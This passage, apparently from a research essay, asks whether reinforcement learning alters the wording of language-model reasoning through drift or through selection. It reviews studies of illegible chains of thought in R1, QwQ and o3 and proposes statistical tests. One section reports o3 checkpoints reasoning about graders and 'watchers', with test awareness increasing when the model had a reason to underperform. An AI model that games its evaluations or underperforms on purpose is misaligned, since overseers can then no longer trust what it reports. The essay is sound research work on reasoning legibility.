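At high-divergence positions, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Training mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible, as both drift and selection would. It rarely made an improbable token the first choice, so these runs offer little evidence that either process produces unusual vocabulary.

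Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, used token entropy to measure how much wording could vary. Of more than a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B, about half had an entropy below 0.01 and only 20% had one above 0.672, close to the 0.69 of an even choice between two tokens. Words with high average entropy included "thus", "wait", "however" and "suppose".

Wang and colleagues then trained models with DAPO but applied the updates only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. Qwen3-8B did about as well as it did with updates on all tokens, and Qwen3-32B scored 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 points higher on AIME 2025. Training only on the other 80% led to much worse results.

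Most of the useful learning happens at the minority of positions where the model is uncertain, but those positions also get the largest random updates. The experiment doesn't distinguish between uses of "thus" that mark a decisive turn in the argument and uses where "so" would do as well.

In a Qwen3-14B run, 86.7% of the positions with the highest entropy after 1,360 steps were also among the highest in the base model. This is evidence against widespread fixation, since a choice that settles on one word loses its entropy. It is compatible with moderate drift, because a choice between two words that shifts from 50/50 to 62/38 keeps 96% of its entropy.

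### Nonsense that training can produce

Researchers have also tried to produce strange reasoning deliberately. One group used GRPO to train the 1.5B and 7B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, two small models that had learned from R1's reasoning. The group varied the sampling temperature, KL penalty and length budget, and usually used 128 questions per step with five responses to each.

Sampling at a temperature above 1 makes rare tokens more likely. At 1.5, a token that was a million times less likely than the most likely token becomes only ten thousand times less likely. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model gradually wrote more nonsense when the researchers combined a temperature of 1.5 with a small entropy reward (coefficient 0.005). Accuracy rose or held steady in several of these runs. The model wrote little or no nonsense without the entropy reward or at a temperature of 1.3.

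Neutral drift is an unlikely cause of the stray words. The entropy reward directly selected for improbable text. Many of the same tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", also appeared in runs with different random seeds, and chance alone would rarely pick the same few from such a large vocabulary. The words appeared between passages of coherent reasoning and did not seem to affect it, so they may still have had almost no effect on the answer.

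The run was also too short for neutral drift to explain the nonsensical text, one example of which came from step 188 of 234. With the random steps of 0.0125 assumed earlier, a word's log-odds would typically change by about 0.2 over 234 updates, whereas going from a probability of one in a million to one in a thousand requires a change of 6.9.

A longer run on about 64,000 problems from the Big-Math dataset is harder to interpret. Training at a temperature of 1.5 was enough to produce nonsense without the entropy reward, and the trained model wrote some nonsense even at a temperature of 1. The researchers had no explanation for the difference. Hitchhiking is possible, because many successful rollouts at 1.5 would contain stray tokens. A weaker form of drift is also possible, in which the model first becomes good at ignoring those tokens.

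The same group tried KL coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1. A negative coefficient rewards the model for diverging from the reference model. In runs with negative coefficients, models often solved the problem in normal English and then added long strings of repeated characters, in one example hundreds of punctuation marks. This nonsense was an easy way to earn the extra reward, so it was also a result of selection. Some runs with a coefficient of −0.05 and a temperature of 0.3 stayed legible through two passes over GSM8K.

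The length experiments tested whether pressure to be brief would produce a compressed private language. The 7B model's reward fell by 0.002 for each token by which its response differed from a target length. With a mixture of 10-token and 500-token targets, the model averaged around 270 tokens on the short ones after 8,000 examples. Its accuracy was 86.5% on the short targets and 88.8% on the long ones.

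In a longer run with a target of 50 tokens, the model mostly stopped doing useful calculations and matched the target length exactly. A run with a milder penalty and gradually falling targets ended with responses of around 180 tokens, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The reasoning was still mostly readable. In these small models, selection for brevity shortened the reasoning without turning it into a new code.

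Pressure to write more can make reasoning unintelligible. A developer who trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to forecast events found that the reasoning naturally grew shorter, and added a reward for staying near a target length. At 600 tokens the text looked normal, at 1,000 it became strange, and at 1,600 it was gibberish. Higher temperatures sped up the change. The developer did not keep the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that selection for length can combine with neutral drift in content. The reward favoured more words but no particular words, so the content of the padding could drift.

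### Whether separate runs move apart

Drift should cause two runs from the same starting model to differ in wording. Sullivan and Koller tested this most directly. They trained three small base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K with DAPO and, separately, with supervised fine-tuning, using five random seeds for each.

They measured legibility by showing another model part of a chain of thought, without the question, and asking it to guess the answer that followed. They repeated this with ten different fractions of the text and compared the results for the two training methods. A negative score means text from reinforcement learning was less legible than text from fine-tuning.

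| Readers | Checkpoints | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outside models | Best accuracy | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Three outside models | Matched accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Runs with other seeds | Best accuracy | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Runs with other seeds | Matched accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

The Llama and Gemma runs were less legible to each other after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction. This is the result most favourable to drift, but the comparison with fine-tuning weakens it. All the fine-tuned runs learned to imitate the same example solutions, which should make them legible to each other. The runs trained by reinforcement learning could be less so just because they had no shared text to imitate.

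In all four comparisons for Llama and Gemma, the gaps are also smaller for readers from other runs than for outside readers. If the two scales are comparable, the runs shared part of the change, as expected if selection acted on a shared starting point.

Sullivan and Koller attribute the change to the discovery of new behaviour. Qwen already solved many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, and its text became no less legible to outside readers. Llama and Gemma nearly tripled their accuracy and changed more. Neutral drift doesn't require a new task, so Qwen's wording should have drifted too. But the test probably wouldn't detect this, because replacing "so" with "thus" doesn't make an answer harder to guess. The test detects a loss of useful information, which is more likely to involve selection, hitchhiking or error than neutral drift.

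Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on language drift limits the achievable reward. They acknowledge that this result needn't involve the wording of the reasoning. Their definition of drift also covers answers, and the highest-scoring policy puts all its probability on one answer to each question. That alone takes it infinitely far from a human distribution that allows other answers. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that keeping reasoning readable must reduce accuracy.

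### Whether the text is compressed

A small experiment found evidence against a common explanation of odd reasoning, that models compress their reasoning because developers often penalise length. On the same prompts, a Qwen3-4B model trained with extensive reinforcement learning used its vocabulary less evenly in its reasoning than the instruction-tuned version, which the experimenter had asked to think before answering. Its token frequencies had about 0.7 bits less entropy, whereas a model that packed more information into each token should show higher entropy.

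The experiment is weak evidence at best, because token frequencies ignore word order and ordinary answers contain varied adjectives that serve only style. As the experimenter noted, training might remove this variety first and compress the reasoning later, which would show up only in a series of checkpoints.

The result doesn't support drift either. If a model settles on one of two synonyms, entropy falls by at most one bit for each such choice. To account for a drop of 0.7 bits per token, 70% of all tokens would have to be places where the model once chose evenly between two synonyms and now always uses the same one.

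DeepSeek-V3.2 is more concrete evidence against compression. Its developers trained it with a length penalty, and late in a long chain of thought it drops verbs and abbreviates names. In a puzzle about animals, it shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. One abbreviated passage had 92 tokens, compared with 89 when written in full words.

The model's occasional Chinese phrases include a misspelling that swaps one character for another with the same pronunciation, a typical slip when people type Chinese phonetically. This suggests that the model was imitating hurried human notes. Reinforcement learning may have made that style more common, through selection or the sharpening described earlier, but a random walk isn't needed to explain either the abbreviations or the misspelling.

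### Illegible reasoning in released models

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by Arun Jose, evaluates 14 models on difficult science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six Claude models. The others were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two models distilled from R1.

A language model graded the reasoning for legibility. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed in random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters, then returned to coherent text for the final answer. The Claude models were much more legible. DeepSeek trained R1 and R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3, which almost never wrote illegible text, so Jose considered reinforcement learning the likely cause of the illegibility. That explanation would fit drift, selection and hitchhiking equally well.

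To test whether the strange text was useful, Jose cut QwQ's reasoning at the point where it became illegible and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 53%. Jose has also described the result as a 36% increase in wrong answers. Both figures would be correct if, for example, accuracy fell from 68% to 32%, which is a relative drop of 53% and raises the share of wrong answers by 36 percentage points.

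Such a large fall suggests that the illegible text was not neutral, but the cut also removed any readable reasoning that came later. Jose first graded the text in chunks of about 5,000 characters, and chunks of 500 gave similar results, so the large chunks weren't the problem. A better control would cut fully legible chains of thought at the same points. If accuracy fell as much there, the loss would come from stopping early.

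Jose acknowledged that removing text also puts a model in an unfamiliar situation. He pointed to earlier work in which training on paraphrased reasoning reduced performance by only 3% to 4%, which suggests that unfamiliar wording alone can't explain a 53% loss. But paraphrasing keeps the content, and an abrupt stop disrupts the model more.

Jose's other test is a more direct check of whether legibility is a neutral choice. He sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question and measured the correlation between legibility and correctness. It was positive for some questions and negative for others, with an average of 0.061. He concluded that illegible reasoning was not generally more effective than legible reasoning.

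A correlation of 0.061 is small but still large enough that the choice of style would not be neutral in training. If half of the responses used each style, it would give an advantage gap of about 0.12 between them. With groups of 16, the effect of selection would then exceed the noise after about 17 updates. This assumes that the style caused the difference in success. If the correlation came from differences in the preceding reasoning instead, the style could only hitchhike on that reasoning.

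#### A faulty server

A more basic problem with the R1 results is that Jose accessed the model through an outside provider, Targon, and a badly configured server can make a model produce nonsense. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with the same code but a different provider, Novita.

| Provider | Average illegibility | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
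|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.31 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita | 2.28 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5 for illegibility, while a fifth of Targon's scored 7 or more. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78% of its answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Both providers appear to have used the same 8-bit number format, so nostalgebraist attributes the difference to some other fault in Targon's setup.

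Jose found this convincing and agreed that his paper didn't properly support some of its conclusions. He still thought the QwQ results were interesting and probably depended less on the provider, though he wasn't confident. He also pointed out that illegible reasoning might help a model but still be less useful than legible reasoning would have been.

The R1 examples are therefore poor evidence that training affects wording. DeepSeek itself reported R1-Zero's faults, but its report doesn't show whether the odd text was random, useful or merely associated with success.

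### The vocabulary of o3

Among well-documented cases, OpenAI's o3 has the strangest vocabulary. In transcripts that OpenAI and Apollo Research published, one passage contains the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and others repeat "overshadow", "vantage" and "watchers". These words also appear beyond a few selected examples. In o3's reasoning about GPQA questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as common as in web text.

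An increase of this size is about 11 units of log-odds. With random steps of 0.0125, the typical displacement would reach 11 units only after about 770,000 updates. The change during training may have been smaller, because the starting model may already have used the word more often than people do on the web. Repetition within a response would also multiply the effect of a small change. Even so, neutral drift alone is unlikely to explain such a high frequency. Hitchhiking through shared parameters is more plausible, as is later training that reinforced the word.

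Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research at first thought that reinforcement learning on capabilities had caused all of o3's odd text. He then saw checkpoints from before safety training, which used words in unusual ways but didn't repeat them to the same extreme degree. He now thinks that safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on the chain of thought, is largely responsible for the repetition.

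If he is right, o3's most famous passages are weak evidence for neutral drift and for 1a3orn's account of repeated words as spandrels, because both explanations concern outcome rewards, not supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning could still have amplified habits from earlier reinforcement learning if its examples contained them.

Others had suggested a bug in the reinforcement learning, a poor starting point or just heavy training pressure. Schoen agreed that his comparison doesn't prove that this kind of fine-tuning must make reasoning less legible. Comparing two checkpoints also can't separate the effect of the supervised examples from the effects of anything else that changed between them.

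The vocabulary, at least, seems older than safety training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation and oversight*, a LessWrong discussion of the earlier checkpoints, includes an excerpt apparently from before safety training that contains the phrase "overshadow parted illusions". Safety training may therefore have turned existing odd words into long repetitions.

nostalgebraist accepts that reinforcement learning probably didn't cause the repetitions, but finds even the earlier o3 text much less legible than that of any other model he has used, including R1-Zero. Since several of those models are more capable than o3 and may have had more reinforcement learning, he doubts that strong training pressure normally leads to such language. Differences in the starting model or the training setup could explain why o3 is unusual.

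Schoen replies that the other developers may have trained their models to write readable reasoning, so the legibility of those models doesn't show what outcome-only training would produce. nostalgebraist objects that this makes the claim almost impossible to test, because illegible models count as evidence for it but legible ones don't count against it. The objection is fair as long as developers don't disclose how they treat the reasoning text, and without that information, comparing companies can't show whether drift is the default. Later OpenAI models don't provide independent evidence either if, as 1a3orn suspects, OpenAI trained them partly on o3's reasoning.

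### How wording changed during training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, give a rare view of a model's wording during a large training run. Their report, published by OpenAI in March 2026, examines o3 checkpoints from before any safety training. It studies "metagaming", which is reasoning that goes beyond what the scenario describes to consider how someone might grade or monitor the model.

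Over this stretch of training, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" became more common and increasingly referred to a grader or monitor outside the scenario. For example, "watchers" came to mean whoever might be checking the model's work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read many transcripts closely to spot such terms.

The growth of metagaming looks like selection. It appeared in both capability and alignment evaluations, and in newer training runs. The share of alignment evaluations in which the model explicitly recognised that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during a training stage that included no alignment training. In one scenario, various signs of test awareness increased clearly only when the model had a reason to underperform. Longer reasoning can't explain the trend, because metagaming also increased where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length.

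Selection for thinking about graders doesn't explain why the model called them "watchers". "Monitors" might have worked just as well, and a chance preference for one word could have spread as the topic became more common. The word would then have hitchhiked on the topic, with drift or the model's existing associations determining which word spread. If separate runs from the same starting model all came to prefer "watchers", that would be evidence against a purely random choice, but the report follows the words in detail through only one run.

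The same checkpoints already produced other peculiar language. In a passage about whether anyone could detect a forbidden use of code, the model writes, "They can inspect vantage of conversation". In another, it inserts "(makes illusions)" into a sentence about the final reward. These words have no obvious function, but determining whether they are neutral would require comparing the model's success with and without them.

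OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, describes a change that looks more like a swap between synonyms. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes within English sentences. If they worked as well as the English words they replaced, the choice between them would be neutral.

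Even here, drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The increase from GPT-5 is about 34-fold, or 3.5 units of log-odds, and random steps of 0.0125 would typically take around 80,000 updates to cover that. The models may also have had different training data or different penalties for mixing languages. The foreign words were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops, so some of them may result from that breakdown rather than from free choices between equivalent words.

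## How to tell drift from selection in a training run

Researchers testing for drift have to establish that a word choice is neutral before they examine how it changed. This applies to both the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning and the choice between "so" and "thus".

### Checking that a choice is neutral

The direct method is to freeze the model, stop a response just before "so" or "thus", have the model finish the response many times with each word, and compare the success rates. The model has to rewrite the rest of its reasoning each time because a word can affect the answer through the steps that follow it. Unlike deleting text, substituting a word the model might have written anyway doesn't put the model in an unfamiliar situation.

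Distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 51% takes about 39,000 rollouts per word, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Halving the gap quadruples this number. In the earlier example of a choice with its own parameter, drift was noticeable only if the gap was less than 0.3 percentage points, and showing that a gap is that small takes about 476,000 rollouts per word. For a preference shared across many contexts, the limit was about 0.01 points, and showing that a gap is below it would take more than 400 million rollouts per word.

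Using the same random draws for both versions reduces the number of responses the comparison needs, because many pairs will then continue identically. If only 5% of pairs differ in outcome, about 48,000 pairs are enough for the 0.3-point limit.

This check requires fresh rollouts, not the ones used in training. If "thus" became more common by drift, it did so because it happened to appear more often in successful training rollouts, so those rollouts will show an association with success even though the word is neutral. The fresh rollouts should preferably come from several checkpoints, since a choice can stop being neutral during training.

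### Repeating the run

Suppose several runs start from the same model and differ only in their random seeds. Drift should make "thus" more common in some runs and less common in others, with an average change in log-odds near zero. Selection should move the log-odds in the same direction in every run.

Three runs are too few to judge by direction alone, because drift will move all three the same way one time in four. With six runs, the chance is 3%. Tracking many neutral choices at once requires fewer runs. If two runs each change the log-odds of 100 word pairs, the changes in one run should be uncorrelated with those in the other under drift. A correlation above about 0.2 would be evidence against drift, though the threshold is somewhat higher if the pairs share parameters.

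Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a word is useful, because hitchhiking, clipping and sharpening can also change a word's frequency in the same direction across runs. If chance establishes a word and selection then maintains it, different runs will settle on different words, but each run will keep the word it settled on.

Several experiments have compared seeds, but they measured behaviour rather than neutral wording. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly models' behaviour depended on their reasoning after reinforcement learning. With a reward for accuracy, the effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs. Each result was statistically significant on its own, so a researcher with one run could have reported a significant effect of either sign. With a reward for faithful reasoning, all three effects were positive, but the variation between runs still exceeded the difference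 between the two rewards.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the initial adapter weights and the order of the data produced about twice as much variance as the sampling error that papers usually report. A difference between two checkpoints therefore means little until we know how much two runs of the same recipe differ.

Runs agree when the reward clearly favours a behaviour. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 7B and 32B models to write code, with three seeds per setting. Stricter filtering of the tests consistently produced more programs that exceeded their resource limits, and results differed much more between settings than between seeds. When Mao and colleagues used true rewards, all four runs from the last pretraining checkpoint rose from 2.5% accuracy to between 61.5% and 90.5%. By contrast, their coin-toss runs from a single mid-training checkpoint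 ended far apart.

### Following a word over time

Drift and selection also differ in how quickly changes accumulate. Quadrupling the number of updates doubles the typical displacement in log-odds under drift and quadruples it under steady selection.

One word's path is too irregular to show this, so the average has to cover many words or runs. Other parts of training can change the curve's shape. A KL penalty eventually stops the displacement from growing, and selection slows as a word's probability approaches 100%. Repeated updates on the same rollouts make drift look directed over short intervals.

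Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have come closest to running this test in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They took reasoning written by the base model, measured each token's log-probability at successive checkpoints, and fitted a straight line to each token's path. The line typically explained more than 70% of the variation ($R^2 > 0.7$) in all 13 settings, which covered different models, algorithms, learning rates and numbers of rollouts. "Wait" and "but" steadily became more likely, while "earlier" and "alternatively" became less likely.

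A good linear fit is weaker evidence of a trend than it seems. Nelson and Kang (1983) showed in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that fitting a line to a trendless random walk gives an $R^2$ of about 0.44 on average, however long the series. By our calculation, about a quarter of long random walks exceed 0.7. In the main run that Wang and colleagues examined, over 70% of the model's weights had an $R^2$ above 0.7. Random walks are very unlikely to produce such a high share in setting after setting, so most of the movement must have been systematic.

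This doesn't rule out drift in neutral wording, because the measurements include useful tokens as well as neutral ones. Tokens that changed less also followed straight lines less closely. To explain the linear paths, Wang and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions the GRPO update stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of successful responses at the start of training. The earlier calculation showed that this average is zero for a neutral choice with its own parameter. Their theory therefore predicts steady movement for useful words, and for neutral words only if they share parameters with something useful.

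One way to tell drift from selection without fitting a line is to compare the changes in the first and second halves of a run. Under drift, the two changes should be unrelated across many neutral word pairs, whereas under steady selection, a word that gained in the first half should usually keep gaining in the second.

### The frequency increment test

Population geneticists have a standard test of this kind for a single series. Alison Feder, Sergey Kryazhimskiy and Joshua Plotkin proposed the *frequency increment test* in 2013 and published it in the journal *Genetics* in 2014. If an allele has frequency $v_i$ at time $t_i$, the test rescales each change as

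$$Y_i = \frac{v_i - v_{i-1}}{\sqrt{2\,v_{i-1}(1-v_{i-1})(t_i - t_{i-1})}}$$

The expected size of a random change depends on the current frequency and the length of the interval, and dividing by the square root removes both effects. Under drift, the values of $Y$ are then normally distributed with mean zero and constant variance. A t-test checks whether their average differs from zero. The test estimates the noise from the series itself, so researchers don't need to know the population size.

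For example, suppose a variant's share goes from 50% to 55%, 61%, 64% and 70% at equal intervals. The test gives p = 0.006, so drift is an unlikely explanation. If the share instead goes from 50% to 62%, 54%, 76% and 70%, the total change is the same, but p = 0.57.

#### English verbs

Ahern, Newberry and colleagues applied the test to English in *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016; published in *Nature* in 2017 with Newberry as first author). They took 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", and calculated the share of each form in American texts from 1810 to 2009. The test rejected drift for only six verbs. Four of these were moving towards the irregular form ("dove", "woke", "lit" and "snuck"), although linguists had generally expected verbs to become regular.

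Ahern and colleagues also studied the rise of "do" in English, as when "You asked not" became "You did not ask". The test rejected drift for negative statements and commands but not for questions, where "do" first became common. They suggest that "do" may have spread by chance in questions before selection favoured it elsewhere. Similarly, a word can become common in a model's reasoning by chance before the model learns to use it.

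In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) reran the verb analysis with the years grouped in different ways. With most groupings, the test still flagged three to seven verbs, but not always the same ones. "Sneak" was significant with almost every grouping into periods of roughly equal word counts, but never with periods of equal length. In simulations of pure drift, merging years also increased the number of false positives, probably because it smooths out the noise that the test relies on.

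The test can also miss real selection. It has little power when a form is close to 0% or 100%, or when selection reverses direction partway through. "Burn" was already 86% regular in the first period of the original analysis. Using ten-year periods, Karjus and colleagues found that its regular share rose from 36% to 62% and then 82%, which looks much more like selection. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (2023), which estimates population size and selection strength for each verb, also finds selection on "burn" (p = 0.004) and on "spill". Ahern and colleagues had given both verbs as examples of change that drift could explain.

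#### Applying the test to checkpoints

Training checkpoints avoid the problem of grouping years. A researcher with access to the model can read the probability of "thus" in a fixed text at each checkpoint, with no sampling error. For a closed model, the researcher can only count words in its output, and if a word's share is 50%, an estimate from 100 uses has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. *Longitudinal linked-read sequencing reveals ecological and evolutionary responses*, a study of gut bacteria, addresses a similar problem by treating its counts as random draws from an underlying frequency.

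The formula needs adjusting because it assumes Wright–Fisher variance, which plain gradient updates don't have. If a word's probability $p$ changes mainly through the word's own gradient, the equivalent test divides each change in log-odds by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If it changes mainly through shared parameters, the changes in log-odds need no rescaling. Checkpoints should also be far enough apart that they don't split a set of updates on the same rollouts.

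Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, notes that the original test is unbiased only if the population size stays constant. In training, the equivalent of population size changes whenever the learning rate changes or the model starts solving more problems on every attempt. Nishino corrects for this by comparing the gene of interest with several independent reference genes. In training, word pairs already shown to be neutral could serve as the references.

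Word frequency should also affect drift differently in training than in English. Ahern and colleagues found that among English verbs consistent with drift, the rarer ones had smaller inferred populations and so drifted more. Speakers get a better estimate of how others use a word when they hear it often. Under plain policy-gradient training, each use of a word instead adds another random change to the parameters that produce it, so a common word should drift faster than a rare one if each word has its own parameter, shared across all its uses.

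A run that passes the test for drift could still involve selection. *Inference of Selection from Genetic Time Series* finds good power to detect selection when population size times selective advantage exceeds about 10, whereas drift dominates when this product is below about 1. With the effective population of 1,600 from earlier, these limits correspond to gaps in success rate of about 3 and 0.3 percentage points. Selection could easily be mistaken for drift when the gap is between these two values.

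We estimate that in a run of 1,410 updates with groups of 16 and a 50/50 choice of word, an ideal test would detect a gap of 1.9 points 80% of the time. Detecting a gap of 0.3 points would take nearly 40 such runs, or about 880,000 rollouts. Direct substitution would need about as many to detect the same gap, so tracking the word's frequency saves rollouts only if the runs already exist.

### Changing the number of rollouts

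Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 at a fixed step size should halve the spread of a drifting word's log-odds across runs. If selection moves the word, the average change in its log-odds should stay about the same. Detecting the change in spread reliably would take about 17 runs at each group size for a single choice, or fewer if each run contains many independent neutral choices.

The experiment should use plain gradient descent, because Adam can cancel the effect of a larger group. It should make only one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect. It should also use problems that the model solves about half the time, so that nearly every group produces an update at either group size.

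Wang and colleagues varied the number of rollouts and, in a separate run, replaced AdamW with plain gradient descent. The paths stayed close to linear in both cases. This again suggests that systematic pushes dominate overall, but Wang and colleagues didn't compare how far repeated runs spread apart.

### Planting a neutral choice

Researchers could create neutral words instead of searching for them. They could fine-tune a model to begin each reasoning step with either "Next:" or "Step:", on examples where a coin toss picks the marker. Because the choice is random, neither marker starts out associated with better reasoning. After swapping the markers to check that they don't affect success, the researchers would train copies of the model in several ways and track the markers' log-odds.

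| Training | Drift | Selection for a useful marker | Hitchhiking | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | Runs differ in direction | Same marker gains in every run | Same marker gains in every run | Common marker tends to gain |
| Coin-toss rewards | Runs differ in direction | No effect | No effect | Common marker tends to gain |
| True rewards, no direct updates to markers | Less spread between runs | No direct effect | Same marker gains in every run | No direct effect |

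If drift alone moves the markers, they should spread about equally far under true and coin-toss rewards, at least early in training and if both rewards are positive half the time. Another run with a small bonus for one marker would show whether the experiment can detect weak selection.

The change should be large enough to measure. With batches of 512 rollouts, ten independent markers in each and a step size of 0.1, drift would typically move a marker from 50% to about 56% over 1,410 updates. The fine-tuning must teach the model to choose each marker independently, because a model that repeats its first choice produces much less noise.

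Starting the markers at 90% and 10% would help separate drift from clipping and sharpening. Under drift, the rarer marker should gain in about half of the runs, but clipping and sharpening should make it lose in most of them. Very long runs could also show how often the rarer marker takes over. The earlier estimate for plain gradient updates was about 26% of the time, compared with 10% under the Wright–Fisher model. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) applies that model to a shared corpus to which language models add text.

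#### An experiment with filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They trained Qwen3-235B to answer arithmetic questions after writing filler, such as lists of animals, colours or digits of pi. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, with filler types drawn uniformly from a set of 17. They then tracked which types the model chose.

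On four-digit multiplication, the model settled on the NATO alphabet, colours and fruits as filler after around 30 steps. On problems with several nested operations, its choice of filler was still changing late in training. Before training, the type of filler affected accuracy on multiplication, but no type improved accuracy on the nested problems. We would expect this pattern if selection acted on the filler in multiplication and drift acted on it in the nested problems, where the choice seemed not to matter.

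However, drift does not easily explain how fast the changes happened. On both tasks, several types almost disappeared early in training. A fall from 6% to 0.1% requires a change of about 4 in log-odds, while 30 random steps of 0.0125 typically add up to 0.07. The updates in this experiment may have been larger, but they would have to be about 60 times as large for drift to explain the fall.

Baherwani and colleagues also applied the advantage only to the answer tokens, so the filler never received the sequence-level credit that neutral drift depends on. The filler's probabilities could change only through parameters it shared with the answers. The experiment would test drift directly if it also applied the advantage to the filler and repeated the nested problems with several seeds and with coin-toss rewards.
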